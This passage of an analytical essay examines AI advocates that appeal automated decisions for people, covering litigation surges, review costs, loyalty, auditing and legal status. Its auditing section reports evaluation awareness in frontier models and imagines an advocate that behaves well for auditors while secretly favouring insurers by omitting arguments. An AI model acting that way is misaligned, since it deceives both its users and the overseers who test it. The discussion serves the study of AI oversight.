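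The evidence from Australia is stronger. The Fair Work Commission, which handles dismissal disputes, received 44,039 claims in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, which was a record, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. Its president, Adam Hatcher, said that its workload had grown by more than 70 percent in three years, that nothing in the labour market explained this, and that AI-generated language was now widespread in applications (QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026)). According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), the Commission thinks fewer people abandon a claim before filing it because AI gives them a plan and an estimate of their chances.

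### Backlogs with other causes

British tribunals show how a queue can grow for other reasons. At the end of March 2026, the tribunals that hear disputes between individuals and the state had almost 330,000 open cases, more than at their previous peak of 313,000 in 2013. The Institute for Fiscal Studies report explains this without mentioning AI. The backlog began to grow quickly in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the causes differ by tribunal:

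- For asylum, about two thirds of the upward pressure on appeals since 2016 came from more people claiming asylum, and most of the rest came from the government deciding claims faster.
- For children with special educational needs, 56 percent of the increase since 2016–17 came from more families asking councils for support. The other 44 percent came from more appeals per request.
- For PIP, appeals fell by 8 percent between 2019–20 and 2025–26, although applications rose by 9 percent.

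AI may have contributed to the rise in appeals per request for special educational needs. But for more than a decade, nearly all of these appeals have succeeded at least in part, so families have good reason to appeal with or without AI.

The PIP figures are hard to reconcile with a flood of appeals, because benefits claimants should be among the people AI helps most. But Loosemore writes that benefit appeals have risen by more than 60 percent since 2022. The PIP figures and Loosemore's could both be right if appeals were still unusually low in 2022 after the pandemic, since much of the rise would then be a recovery.

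### People without lawyers in US courts

US federal courts have better data, since their records show whether each side has a lawyer. According to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), people without lawyers filed an average of 23,210 cases a year between 2005 and 2022 and 41,490 in 2025, and their share of all filings rose. Another 29,323 such cases arrived in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

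These are mostly lawsuits, not appeals against automated decisions, but they show what people do when legal writing becomes cheap. The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. The number of defendants without a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. The increase was concentrated in types of case where most of the work is writing the first document, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and barely appeared in fields like patents.

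Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone gained access to the tools at the same time, which left no comparison group. As a further check, they ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested this detector on legal documents. The detector raised only one false alarm among 800 older complaints, which partly answers the objection, though it could still miss AI text that someone has edited. Georgetown Law's argument about economic hardship doesn't fit these figures well, because people who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants, and the increase is among people who sue. Its suggestion that more people may have had to sue for themselves is harder to dismiss, because the largest jump came in 2025, when federal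 agencies were dropping cases they would once have brought on the public's behalf.

Since 2019, federal cases without lawyers have risen by 62 percent while cases with lawyers have fallen by 3 percent, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). A general growth in lawsuits therefore can't explain the rise in cases without lawyers.

Cases also create more work on average. The average case involving someone without a lawyer now produces 23.3 entries in the court's records, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. For cases with lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Courts still take about as long to finish a case as they did before the pandemic, so judges seem to have absorbed the extra work so far.

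Shah and Levy worry that benefits agencies will face a growing queue of lawsuits. Yet *The New Pro Se* found that the share of people suing without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security cases. People who bring those cases ask a judge to find a legal error in an agency's records, which may be harder to do with a chatbot than telling their own story.

### Citations that somebody has to check

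An AI can invent a court ruling in a second, but a clerk may need several minutes to establish that it doesn't exist. *Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI Dokumente* (2026), in which the German campaign group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst summarizes a news report, puts the number of court cases with AI errors at more than 1,300 by April 2026. The errors include rulings that don't exist and real judgments that the AI misrepresented. Lawyers make these mistakes too. The count covers only errors that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how often AI-written documents contain them.

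The Neue Richtervereinigung points out that German courts must examine AI-written submissions carefully even when parts are irrelevant or invented. Judges at the social court in Gelsenkirchen often see long documents that copy standard arguments without fitting them to the case (Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen, *Pressemappe 2026*, 2026). In the insurer example, if each appeal cited ten rulings and a clerk needed three minutes to look up each one, the time per appeal would double to an hour, and the 20,000 appeals would take 20,000 hours.

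Some of this work can go back to the person who files. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI for a document in a Fair Work Commission case has had to say when and how they used it and check that the document is correct and relevant, according to the Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026). It is reasonable to expect filers to check for invented rulings, because an advocate with access to a legal database could catch them automatically. But a person who needed AI to understand the law will find it harder to check whether an argument is relevant.

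### Who bears the cost of each response

Fees are quick to introduce. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Australian employer groups want higher fees for dismissal claims, according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*. In November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications to social courts, possibly including a deterrent fee, the newspaper taz (2026) reported. A fee deters people who can't afford it, even if their case is good. People who apply urgently to a social court often need the money for rent or food. Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

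Limits on who can file claims, and how, can protect those who have to answer them. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Clayton Utz) points out that Australian employers pay to answer weak claims. *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload* (Rose, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in June 2026 would let the Fair Work Commission decide some disputes from documents alone and restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless claims. A cap on the number of claims would not limit their length. Extra forms or steps would mainly stop people who appeal without AI, because they tire people but not AI agents. Loosemore expects such obstacles to start an arms race between governments and citizens that both would lose.

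Hiring more staff costs taxpayers or customers money but doesn't stop anyone from appealing. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that British tribunals could have kept their backlogs at the 2021 level with 13 percent more capacity for social security, 21 percent for special educational needs and 35 percent for immigration and asylum. Those increases are large but not unreasonable. US federal courts are harder to expand because only Congress can create more judgeships.

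Clearer rules would make appeals quicker to decide. Loosemore thinks governments will need them, but he regrets that they would also remove grey areas. Marta's insurer could replace "undue hardship" with a list of five situations in which it waives physiotherapy. A reviewer could then settle most appeals in a few minutes, but someone whose hardship wasn't on the list would lose.

Governments could also reduce what people gain by winning. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain bases its benefits budgets on how many entitled people have claimed in the past. If AI helped everyone claim, ministers might cut the payments or narrow the rules, and some of the people who lost out would be those who had claimed successfully all along.

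### AI that reads the appeals

In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools. Some analyse public comments on planning proposals, and others help detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. The vast majority handle only one step. Germany's state justice ministers agreed in June 2026 that AI can help courts in mass litigation by organising the file and setting the two sides' arguments next to each other (Justizministerkonferenz, *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten*, 2026). Interim guidance from 2024 forbids US federal judges to draft opinions with AI. Many US health insurers use AI to decide claims, but that doesn't show how many use it on appeals.

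Much depends on whether the AI may reject appeals. If 4,000 of the 20,000 appeals are good and 16,000 are weak, the AI can confidently approve 2,000 of the good ones. If it may also reject appeals, it correctly rejects 12,800 weak ones and wrongly rejects 400 good ones.

| Who decides | Human review | Good appeals rejected without a human reading them |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 10,000 hours | 0 |
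| AI approves clear cases, people read the rest | 9,000 hours | 0 |
| AI approves and rejects, people read the rest | 2,400 hours | 400 |

The safe arrangement, in which the AI cannot reject anyone, saves only a tenth of the work here. Mello and colleagues recommend it for insurers' first decisions. Almost all the savings come from letting the AI reject people, but then someone contesting an automated decision would receive another one, and experiments with AI judges give little reason to assume that the second would be reliable. A tribunal could let anyone the AI rejects ask for a human, but an AI advocate would always ask, so humans would still have to do most of the work.

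### One agent each, or one for everybody

Another way to reduce the load would be to have one agent handle everyone's requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with giving each person a separate agent, in four simulated settings where people shared a scarce resource. The shared agent produced better results for the group in all four.

The setting closest to a public service was a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients called during the morning, and an agent had to fit each one in before a deadline by moving a routine patient to another time. When each caller had their own agent, between 17 and 52 agents shared one calendar and could message one another. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, separate agents succeeded for 70.5 percent of urgent patients, while a single agent succeeded for 84.3 percent.

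When Opus 5 agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Pushing too hard for their patients was not why the separate agents failed. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, success rose to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent's result.

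Instructions didn't always work so well. In another setting, groups shared a food order or a travel booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A shared agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did, and house rules against overriding other people's choices closed only part of the gap. Agents often paid for the order before reading the message containing the request.

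Reviewers' time is the scarce resource in appeals. If every advocate marks its user's case as urgent, the label stops helping reviewers. A single agent for all of an insurer's customers could rank the cases, but it couldn't be loyal to Marta while deciding that someone else's scan should come first. If the insurer ran it, it would also be a platform agent. The clinic results suggest that people could keep their own advocates if the institution published clear priorities and checked the facts behind each claim of urgency. But none of the simulations included an opponent who wanted the requests to fail, as an insurer might.

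### Are the new appeals worth hearing?

Some people see the surge as overdue. Loosemore expects much of the new demand to be entirely legitimate, and Georgetown Law accuses Shah and Levy of blaming poor people for using the only help they can afford. In Germany, a shortage of lawyers may be one reason people turn to AI. A document from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, cites 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law.

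The US figures partly support this view. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter before AI to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Outright wins stayed below 1 percent. *The New Pro Se* found that AI-written complaints came disproportionately from people filing for the first time, so the new cases don't come mainly from habitual litigants.

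Elsewhere the new claims may be weaker. In Saxony's social courts, claimants won 26.34 percent of the cases that judges decided in 2022 and 21.22 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Nobody has shown that AI caused the decline.

As with insurance appeals, a lower success rate can come with more corrected mistakes, so the cost of each correction matters. Suppose 400 of the insurer's 1,000 appeals were justified at a 1 percent appeal rate, and 4,000 of 20,000 are justified at 20 percent. Each additional correction then takes about 2.6 hours of review. At £40 an hour, that costs a little over £100, which is little to spend on getting someone a scan they need but a lot to spend on a £20 refund.

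If capacity stays the same, even legitimate new appeals lengthen the wait for people who would have appealed without AI, including those with the best cases. British social security appeals took an average of 35 weeks in early 2026, compared with 18 weeks at the start of 2013.

The institution can shorten the queue by making fewer mistakes, and more appeals give it a reason to. At a 1 percent appeal rate, Marta's insurer loses little by refusing scans whenever a record is missing. If every such refusal brought an appeal, asking the patient for the record first would be cheaper than handling the appeals.

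## Does the person escape one opaque system only to depend on another?

Marta might want an AI advocate because she can't check how the insurer's AI decides. But she probably can't check how the advocate works either. The objection goes like this:

1. Marta can't check the insurer's AI, so she has no control over how it treats her.
2. She can't check her advocate either.
3. A person has no control over a system that they can't check.
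4. Using the advocate therefore gives Marta no more control than she had before.

The argument assumes that a person must be able to check a system's work to control it, which isn't always true. A taxi passenger may not know whether the driver has chosen a good route, but still picks the destination, knows on arrival whether it is the right place, and can take a different taxi next time. Marta can tell her advocate to get the scan approved and see whether it succeeds. But her position is worse than the passenger's, because an appeal can fail even with a good advocate.

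The conclusion is also only about control, and Marta may care more about her knee. If the advocate gets her the scan, she is better off even if she never understands how. The objection is stronger in a long dispute. Over years of disability claims, an advocate might make dozens of choices about what to disclose, concede or leave alone, and those choices could shape the person's life as much as the agency's do.

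### What Marta can check herself

Marta can check part of her advocate's work. The appeal letter is about her own treatment, so she would notice a wrong date or a clinic she never visited. She is less able to judge whether the letter cites the right rule, and she can't see what it leaves out. If the advocate never mentions that she could ask for an outside review, she wouldn't find out from the letter.

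*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, reports several views on how far to trust AI in a legal case. One respondent warned that people who relied on it blindly could overlook risks, but thought it could also point out things they had missed. Another would never rely on it in a dispute. A third worried about technology more generally: "Instead of self-determination, we are moving towards external determination."

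The first respondent's approach of using the AI to supplement one's own judgment works for anything the AI shows the user, but it doesn't protect against omissions. An advocate that favoured the insurer could do most of its damage by leaving things out. Marta could ask the advocate to list the arguments it considered and rejected, with reasons, and a friend or caseworker could check the list. But the list would come from the same system and might have the same gaps.

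### Clients can't check their lawyers either

People have long relied on experts whose work they can't assess. Few clients could tell whether their lawyer missed a good argument, but people still think lawyers are worth having. If being unable to assess an AI advocate's work is a reason not to use one, it seems to be a reason not to use a lawyer either.

Clients can rely on lawyers without being able to check their work because lawyers owe them loyalty, confidentiality and competence, and a lawyer who breaches these duties can face suspension, disbarment or a lawsuit. In *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, Swisher imagines a future AI lawyer that knows more law than any human and never tires, but he argues that "what makes lawyers special is legal ethics", more than their skill. Comparable legal duties for AI advocates would have to fall on the companies that make them.

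Swisher thinks an AI could learn these values and might follow them more reliably than human lawyers, who sometimes ignore their own principles, because an AI, at least for now, can't disregard the constraints built into it. Later evidence counts against this. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' debate training didn't follow its instructions to be honest. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that agents can fail to follow instructions or follow them in ways the user doesn't want.

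According to Swisher, poor communication is among the most common complaints about lawyers, and an AI advocate could keep a complete record of everything it told a client. That record would be easier to check than a lawyer's memory, though it wouldn't explain why the AI chose one argument over another.

He also sees some fairness in giving everybody the same good AI lawyer, since human lawyers vary so much. But the AI's mistakes would also be uniform. Suppose 10,000 patients use the same advocate, and 500 of them qualify for an exception that it doesn't recognise. All 500 could lose. If those patients had many different lawyers, some of the lawyers would know about the exception. On the other hand, 500 identical mistakes are easier to spot than 500 different ones, and a single update could fix them for everyone who appeals later.

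### An opaque helper and an opaque opponent

The insurer's AI serves a company that saves money when Marta loses, while her advocate is supposed to help her win. A person who can't check either system still has good reason to prefer the one meant to help them.

This reply works only if the advocate is likely enough to be loyal. As an invented example, suppose Marta has a 60 percent chance of winning with a loyal advocate and a 5 percent chance with one that secretly favours the insurer. If *p* is the probability that her advocate is loyal, her overall chance of winning is 60*p* + 5(1 − *p*) percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on what she would do without the advocate.

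| Without the advocate, Marta would | Her chance of winning | The advocate helps if the probability that it is loyal is |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0% | Anything at all |
| Write a short letter herself | 30% | Above 45% |
| Get help from a free caseworker | 50% | Above 82% |

Even a dubious AI advocate improves the odds for someone who would otherwise give up. Someone with access to a good caseworker needs to be fairly confident in the AI before switching. The objection that the person ends up depending on another opaque system is therefore weakest for people with the least help.

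The calculation leaves out other risks. Marta has to give the advocate her medical records, and a disloyal advocate could pass them on or accept a poor settlement that ends her right to appeal.

### The maker's interests

How an advocate's maker earns money affects how far users should trust it. Claimable earns a fee for each appeal, which gives it a reason to file many, including weak ones. A company that took a share of users' winnings would have less interest in small claims. A free advocate needs other funding, which insurers might be willing to provide. An advocate's maker might also sell AI to insurers, under contracts that could be worth millions, far more than the $50 it might earn from Marta's appeal.

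A small company with no such conflict could build an advocate on a large company's model. Kapoor and colleagues think this is too fragile, because the large company could change its strategy or restrict access. They favour models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. If Marta ran the advocate on her own computer, nobody could quietly change its instructions afterwards, but she still couldn't tell how its training had shaped it.

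Users may also mistake flattery for loyalty. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that AI that flatters people makes them more dependent on it. A loyal advocate would sometimes have to tell Marta that her case is hopeless, or that she misremembered how many sessions she had. But a company that wants her to come back has a reason to make its advocate agreeable, and Marta might trust that advocate more.

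### When both sides run on the same model

Marta may not need to understand the argument if the reviewer does. This is the basic idea of debate, in which the judge only has to follow the last small step. But the reviewer's understanding doesn't protect her in decisions that never reach a reviewer, such as whether to appeal or accept the insurer's offer. Debate also assumes that her advocate will notice what the insurer's AI got wrong.

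Suppose both AIs run on the same company's model. This helps Marta in one way, because it removes the capability gap. But suppose the model wrongly applies a rule that treatment outside the insurer's network never counts towards the physiotherapy requirement. The insurer's AI refuses the scan, and Marta's advocate tells her that the refusal is correct. She doesn't appeal, and the reviewer never hears about the dispute.

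Using a different company's model should reduce this risk, but two studies from 2025 suggest that it may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, their wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 percent and about 13 percent.

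With other features such as accuracy held constant, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. Most of the agreement therefore remained even when the models came from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who know little about a subject would probably also cluster on them. The figures also don't show how often a second model errs when the first one does, which is what Marta would most like to know.

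The other study, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so simple agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The researchers' measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

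κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of questions with four possible answers would agree on about 65 percent by chance, because both would be right on 64 percent and share a wrong answer on a little over 1 percent. If they actually agree on 79 percent, κ is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A κ of zero would mean they are no more alike than two independent models with the same accuracy. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

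Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Both studies used models that are now old, and if the trend has continued, the mistakes of the strongest current models are even more alike.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Marta would therefore gain little by asking several AIs whether to appeal and following the majority.

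But at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. A vote loses that answer when the majority overrules the one model that has it. An appeal might make better use of it, because the reviewer can look up a clause that allows treatment outside the network even if only one model found it. So Marta should ask several AIs for reasons to appeal and check the best reasons against the policy.

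### When the reviewer is an AI too

Shared mistakes are more dangerous if an AI also reviews the appeal. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, compared with 67 percent of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, made by another company. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent.

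Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model marks the model's answer correct. The judges also underrated more accurate models. An AI reviewer could therefore confirm an insurer's error and reject a correction from a more accurate advocate.

Going to a different institution may not help either. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference. Still, if one model underrates an applicant, the next is likely to do the same, and the applicant may need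 an advocate whose model doesn't.

### Testing whether an advocate is loyal

Marta can't judge her advocate from one case, but an auditor could study thousands of cases and warn people away from bad advocates. This would work only if the auditor is independent and has the data, and if people have real alternatives.

An auditor needs many cases to detect a small difference between advocates. Suppose a loyal advocate wins 60 percent of appeals and one that slightly favours insurers wins 55 percent. The auditor would need around 1,500 appeals from each, with similar patients, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the second advocate favours only one insurer, perhaps because that insurer is its maker's customer, the auditor would need that many appeals against that insurer alone, and the maker may be the only one with the data.

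An auditor could test the advocate directly by writing a file for a fictional patient, leaving the right to an outside review out of the insurer's letter, and checking whether the advocate mentions that right. The auditor could then run the same file twice, once with an insurer that buys AI from the advocate's maker and once with an insurer that doesn't. A difference between the two responses would be strong evidence of disloyalty.

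These tests work only if the advocate behaves the same way when it suspects a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An advocate that often recognises tests could tell the auditor's fictional patient about the outside review but not tell Marta.

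The 96 percent figure comes from a single test, which wasn't about loyalty to a user, and it doesn't show that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a further figure from Anthropic's own audits. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company published little about how the choices changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

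OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that tests can make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did better in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the description was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

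If this applies to advocates, an auditor should worry more about the advocate guessing that a test is about loyalty than about it realising that it is being tested. A file with one conspicuous omission makes the test's purpose easy to guess. Auditors could hide the omission among ordinary problems, such as a wrong billing code and a missing signature, so that the advocate might guess that the test was about accuracy.

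With users' permission, independent lawyers could also review a random sample of finished appeals and look for good arguments that the advocate missed. The advocate couldn't predict which cases the lawyers would pick, so it would have to behave well in all of them to be sure of passing. But lawyers are expensive, and even they can't easily tell a disloyal omission from an honest mistake. For users the distinction may not matter much, because either way they lose appeals they might have won.

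Once an audit finds a problem with an advocate, people need to be able to switch to another. Kapoor and colleagues expect a general-purpose agent to learn about its user over years, which would make switching harder than leaving a website. If Marta's everyday assistant handles her appeal, a new advocate would start without her history. Kapoor and colleagues suggest applying data portability rules, which let people take their data to another provider. Replacing the advocate would also come too late for Marta's own appeal, though it would protect the next patient.

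### Being heard through a machine

People may want to have their say as well as win. Even if an AI advocate is loyal and competent, it isn't obvious that Marta has her say when it speaks for her.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work on a task for which the experimenter set a performance goal. One group could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, a second could comment only after hearing that it was final, and a third had no say. Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still rated it fairer than those with no say did. Influence over the outcome therefore explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

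One explanation is that asking for someone's opinion shows that they matter. However, the stakes were tiny compared with a refused scan, and an institution could exploit the effect. An insurer might offer a friendly chat window where patients can describe their frustration after a refusal. They might feel fairly treated even though they can't contest the decision, because nobody will reconsider it.

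In *The humanity in justice and the limits of automated advocacy*, Chan (2025), a barrister who also runs a legal AI company, argues that a human advocate does something for a client that an AI can't. Chan thinks clients want to know that a real person has understood their story and stands behind it. In court, the judge and the public can see that person and question them. Chan argues that this visible human presence helps guarantee dignity and the right to be heard.

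Chan is responding to Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who compared an AI's answers with his own performance before the US Supreme Court. Unikowsky argues that AI advocates are quick and calm, and that if both sides used them, the merits would matter more and the lawyers' skill less. He sees the loss of personal connection between advocates and judges as an advantage. That is reasonable if the aim is a correct ruling, but it doesn't address what the client might lose.

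Swisher discusses a related argument, that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, and an AI can't stand trial as a human can. He suggests that one could punish an AI by deactivating or deleting it, though he doubts this would satisfy the critics. The argument seems weaker for an advocate than for a judge, since an advocate has no authority over Marta and she can tell it to stop.

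Chan's argument is strongest in a courtroom, where a person can tell their story to a judge. Most appeals to insurers happen on paper, and many people never appeal. Without a letter written by an AI, they would usually send nothing. Chan accepts that AI can bring good legal research to people who have gone without it, but wants a human lawyer, whom Marta would have to find and pay, to remain responsible for the result.

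Reviewers may also take a letter less seriously if they think an AI wrote it. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), a study of how lawyers judge legal documents, found that lawyers preferred documents they believed a human had written. If insurance reviewers share that preference, Marta's appeal could be less persuasive once they recognise the AI's style. She could then have to choose between disclosing her advocate's role and being taken seriously.

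Marta could keep more of her own voice if the advocate handled the rules and records and she wrote a paragraph about what the pain stops her from doing. This would take her ten minutes and no legal knowledge. It would matter most in an appeal about "undue hardship", because she knows better than any AI what it is like to lift her father every day. But if the insurer's AI reads the letter and approves the scan, she wins without any person having heard her. She might not mind, but someone who wanted an insurer to acknowledge that it had treated them badly probably would.

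## What rules would AI advocates need in order to work?

Marta can already ask a chatbot to draft her appeal, and she can legally sign and send the letter herself. Legal problems begin when the software does more, such as logging in to her insurer's website, choosing her arguments or accepting an offer for her. An advocate that did all this would need permission to act, access to the records, a clear legal status, a duty of loyalty and somebody to pay for it. It would also need a judge who can reverse the decision, because the other requirements would achieve little without one.

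### Permission to act

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for agents that use websites on someone's behalf:

- Delegation. People who have a right to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't. Blocking the relative blocks the patient's own authority.
- Transparency. Websites should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them.
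- Proportional restriction. A website may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and must use the least restrictive means that works.

If Marta's insurer could protect its servers by limiting how many requests each agent sends, the third principle would rule out a complete ban.

US courts have begun to deal with these questions in a dispute about shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*, describes how it works:

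1. The user asks the assistant to find an item.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The user's own computer, not Perplexity's, contacts Amazon.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a judge in California barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. In August the court sided with Perplexity. It reasoned that the assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on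 Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court left this ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

By the same reasoning, an advocate that worked through Marta's own browser would not be hacking her insurer. But the judges limited their ruling to this assistant and to the hacking laws. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account, expects courts to look closely at what an agent's maker does, and thinks a maker that does too much could become legally responsible for the access. That might apply to a maker whose advocate logged in from the maker's servers.

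The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has since turned to contract law. In September it filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

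Marta's insurer could similarly forbid agents in its website's terms. This would hurt her less than it would hurt a shopper, because she can appeal by post or fax, as Claimable does for its customers. The ban would matter more if her advocate needed the website to download her records or track her claim.

A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would override some of these bans by making large platforms admit registered agents on the same terms as their users. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026, and it went to a Senate committee. The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies this duty only to services with more than 50 million US customers, in fields such as retail, communications and personal finance. A very large bank might be covered, but benefits offices and most employers and insurers probably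 wouldn't be.

The main objection to a general right to use agents is that it costs money and creates security risks. Websites have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. A thief's agent could pretend to act for Marta and download her medical records. The Senate draft tries to address both problems by letting platforms charge reasonable fees for heavy use and having the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules for verifying that a request really comes from the user.

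### Access to records and to the deciding system

Landau and colleagues want US agencies to be able to reproduce any automated decision that someone challenges. The same inputs should give the same output, so an agency must keep the version of the software it used, the model's parameters and thorough records. Private contractors build many of these systems and may claim that the details are trade secrets. Landau and colleagues would therefore write the duty to support challenges into the contract, while the agency can still choose another supplier.

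Reproducing a decision is harder if the software is a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the insurer's model would approve Marta's scan in 30 of 100 runs when her physiotherapy record is missing from the file. If the advocate adds the record, runs the model once and gets an approval, this shows little, because the model might have approved the scan anyway. If the model approves it in 95 of 100 runs with the record added, the record clearly mattered. The advocate could also argue that Marta's original refusal depended partly on luck.

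US rules give people with private health insurance a right to free copies of the documents relevant to their claim, and the GDPR gives people in the EU access to data about themselves. No jurisdiction appears to give individuals a general right to rerun the decision-maker's model on corrected data, although Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this.

Institutions can object that people would use such tests to cheat. An advocate with unlimited runs could find out which facts turn a refusal into an approval, and a dishonest user could then invent them. The insurer could reduce this risk by running the model only on facts supported by documents. That would be enough for Marta, who has one record to add. Bias shows up only across many cases, so a regulator or independent auditor would still need wider access to find it.

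### Legal status and liability

US states let people argue their own cases but generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law for others. What counts as practising law varies by state, but it often includes telling a particular person how the law applies to their situation. An AI advocate that told Marta which argument to make would come close to practising law.

Pattison and colleagues accept that websites may restrict agents to prevent unlicensed legal practice, but their test is whether the conduct would be unlawful if the user did it. Marta may lawfully argue her own appeal, so an advocate that acts only for her seems to do nothing wrong by that test. State authorities could still take action against the company that supplies the advice.

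The best-known US case against an AI legal service was about advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its work. Under the final order of February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The order doesn't stop companies from selling AI help with appeals, but the ban on deceptive advertising applies to the success rates they publish.

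A case in New York tests the licensing rules more directly, although it concerns human volunteers. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train people who aren't lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by debt collectors, including how to fill in a court form that many defendants never return. In 2022 a federal judge held that punishing the volunteers would probably violate their freedom of speech. An appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2025 and sent the case back to the lower court. It agreed that the licensing law restricts speech, but reasoned that the restriction depends on whether the speaker has a licence, not on the message, so the state has to meet a less demanding test. Providers of free AI advocates can't count on First Amendment protection either.

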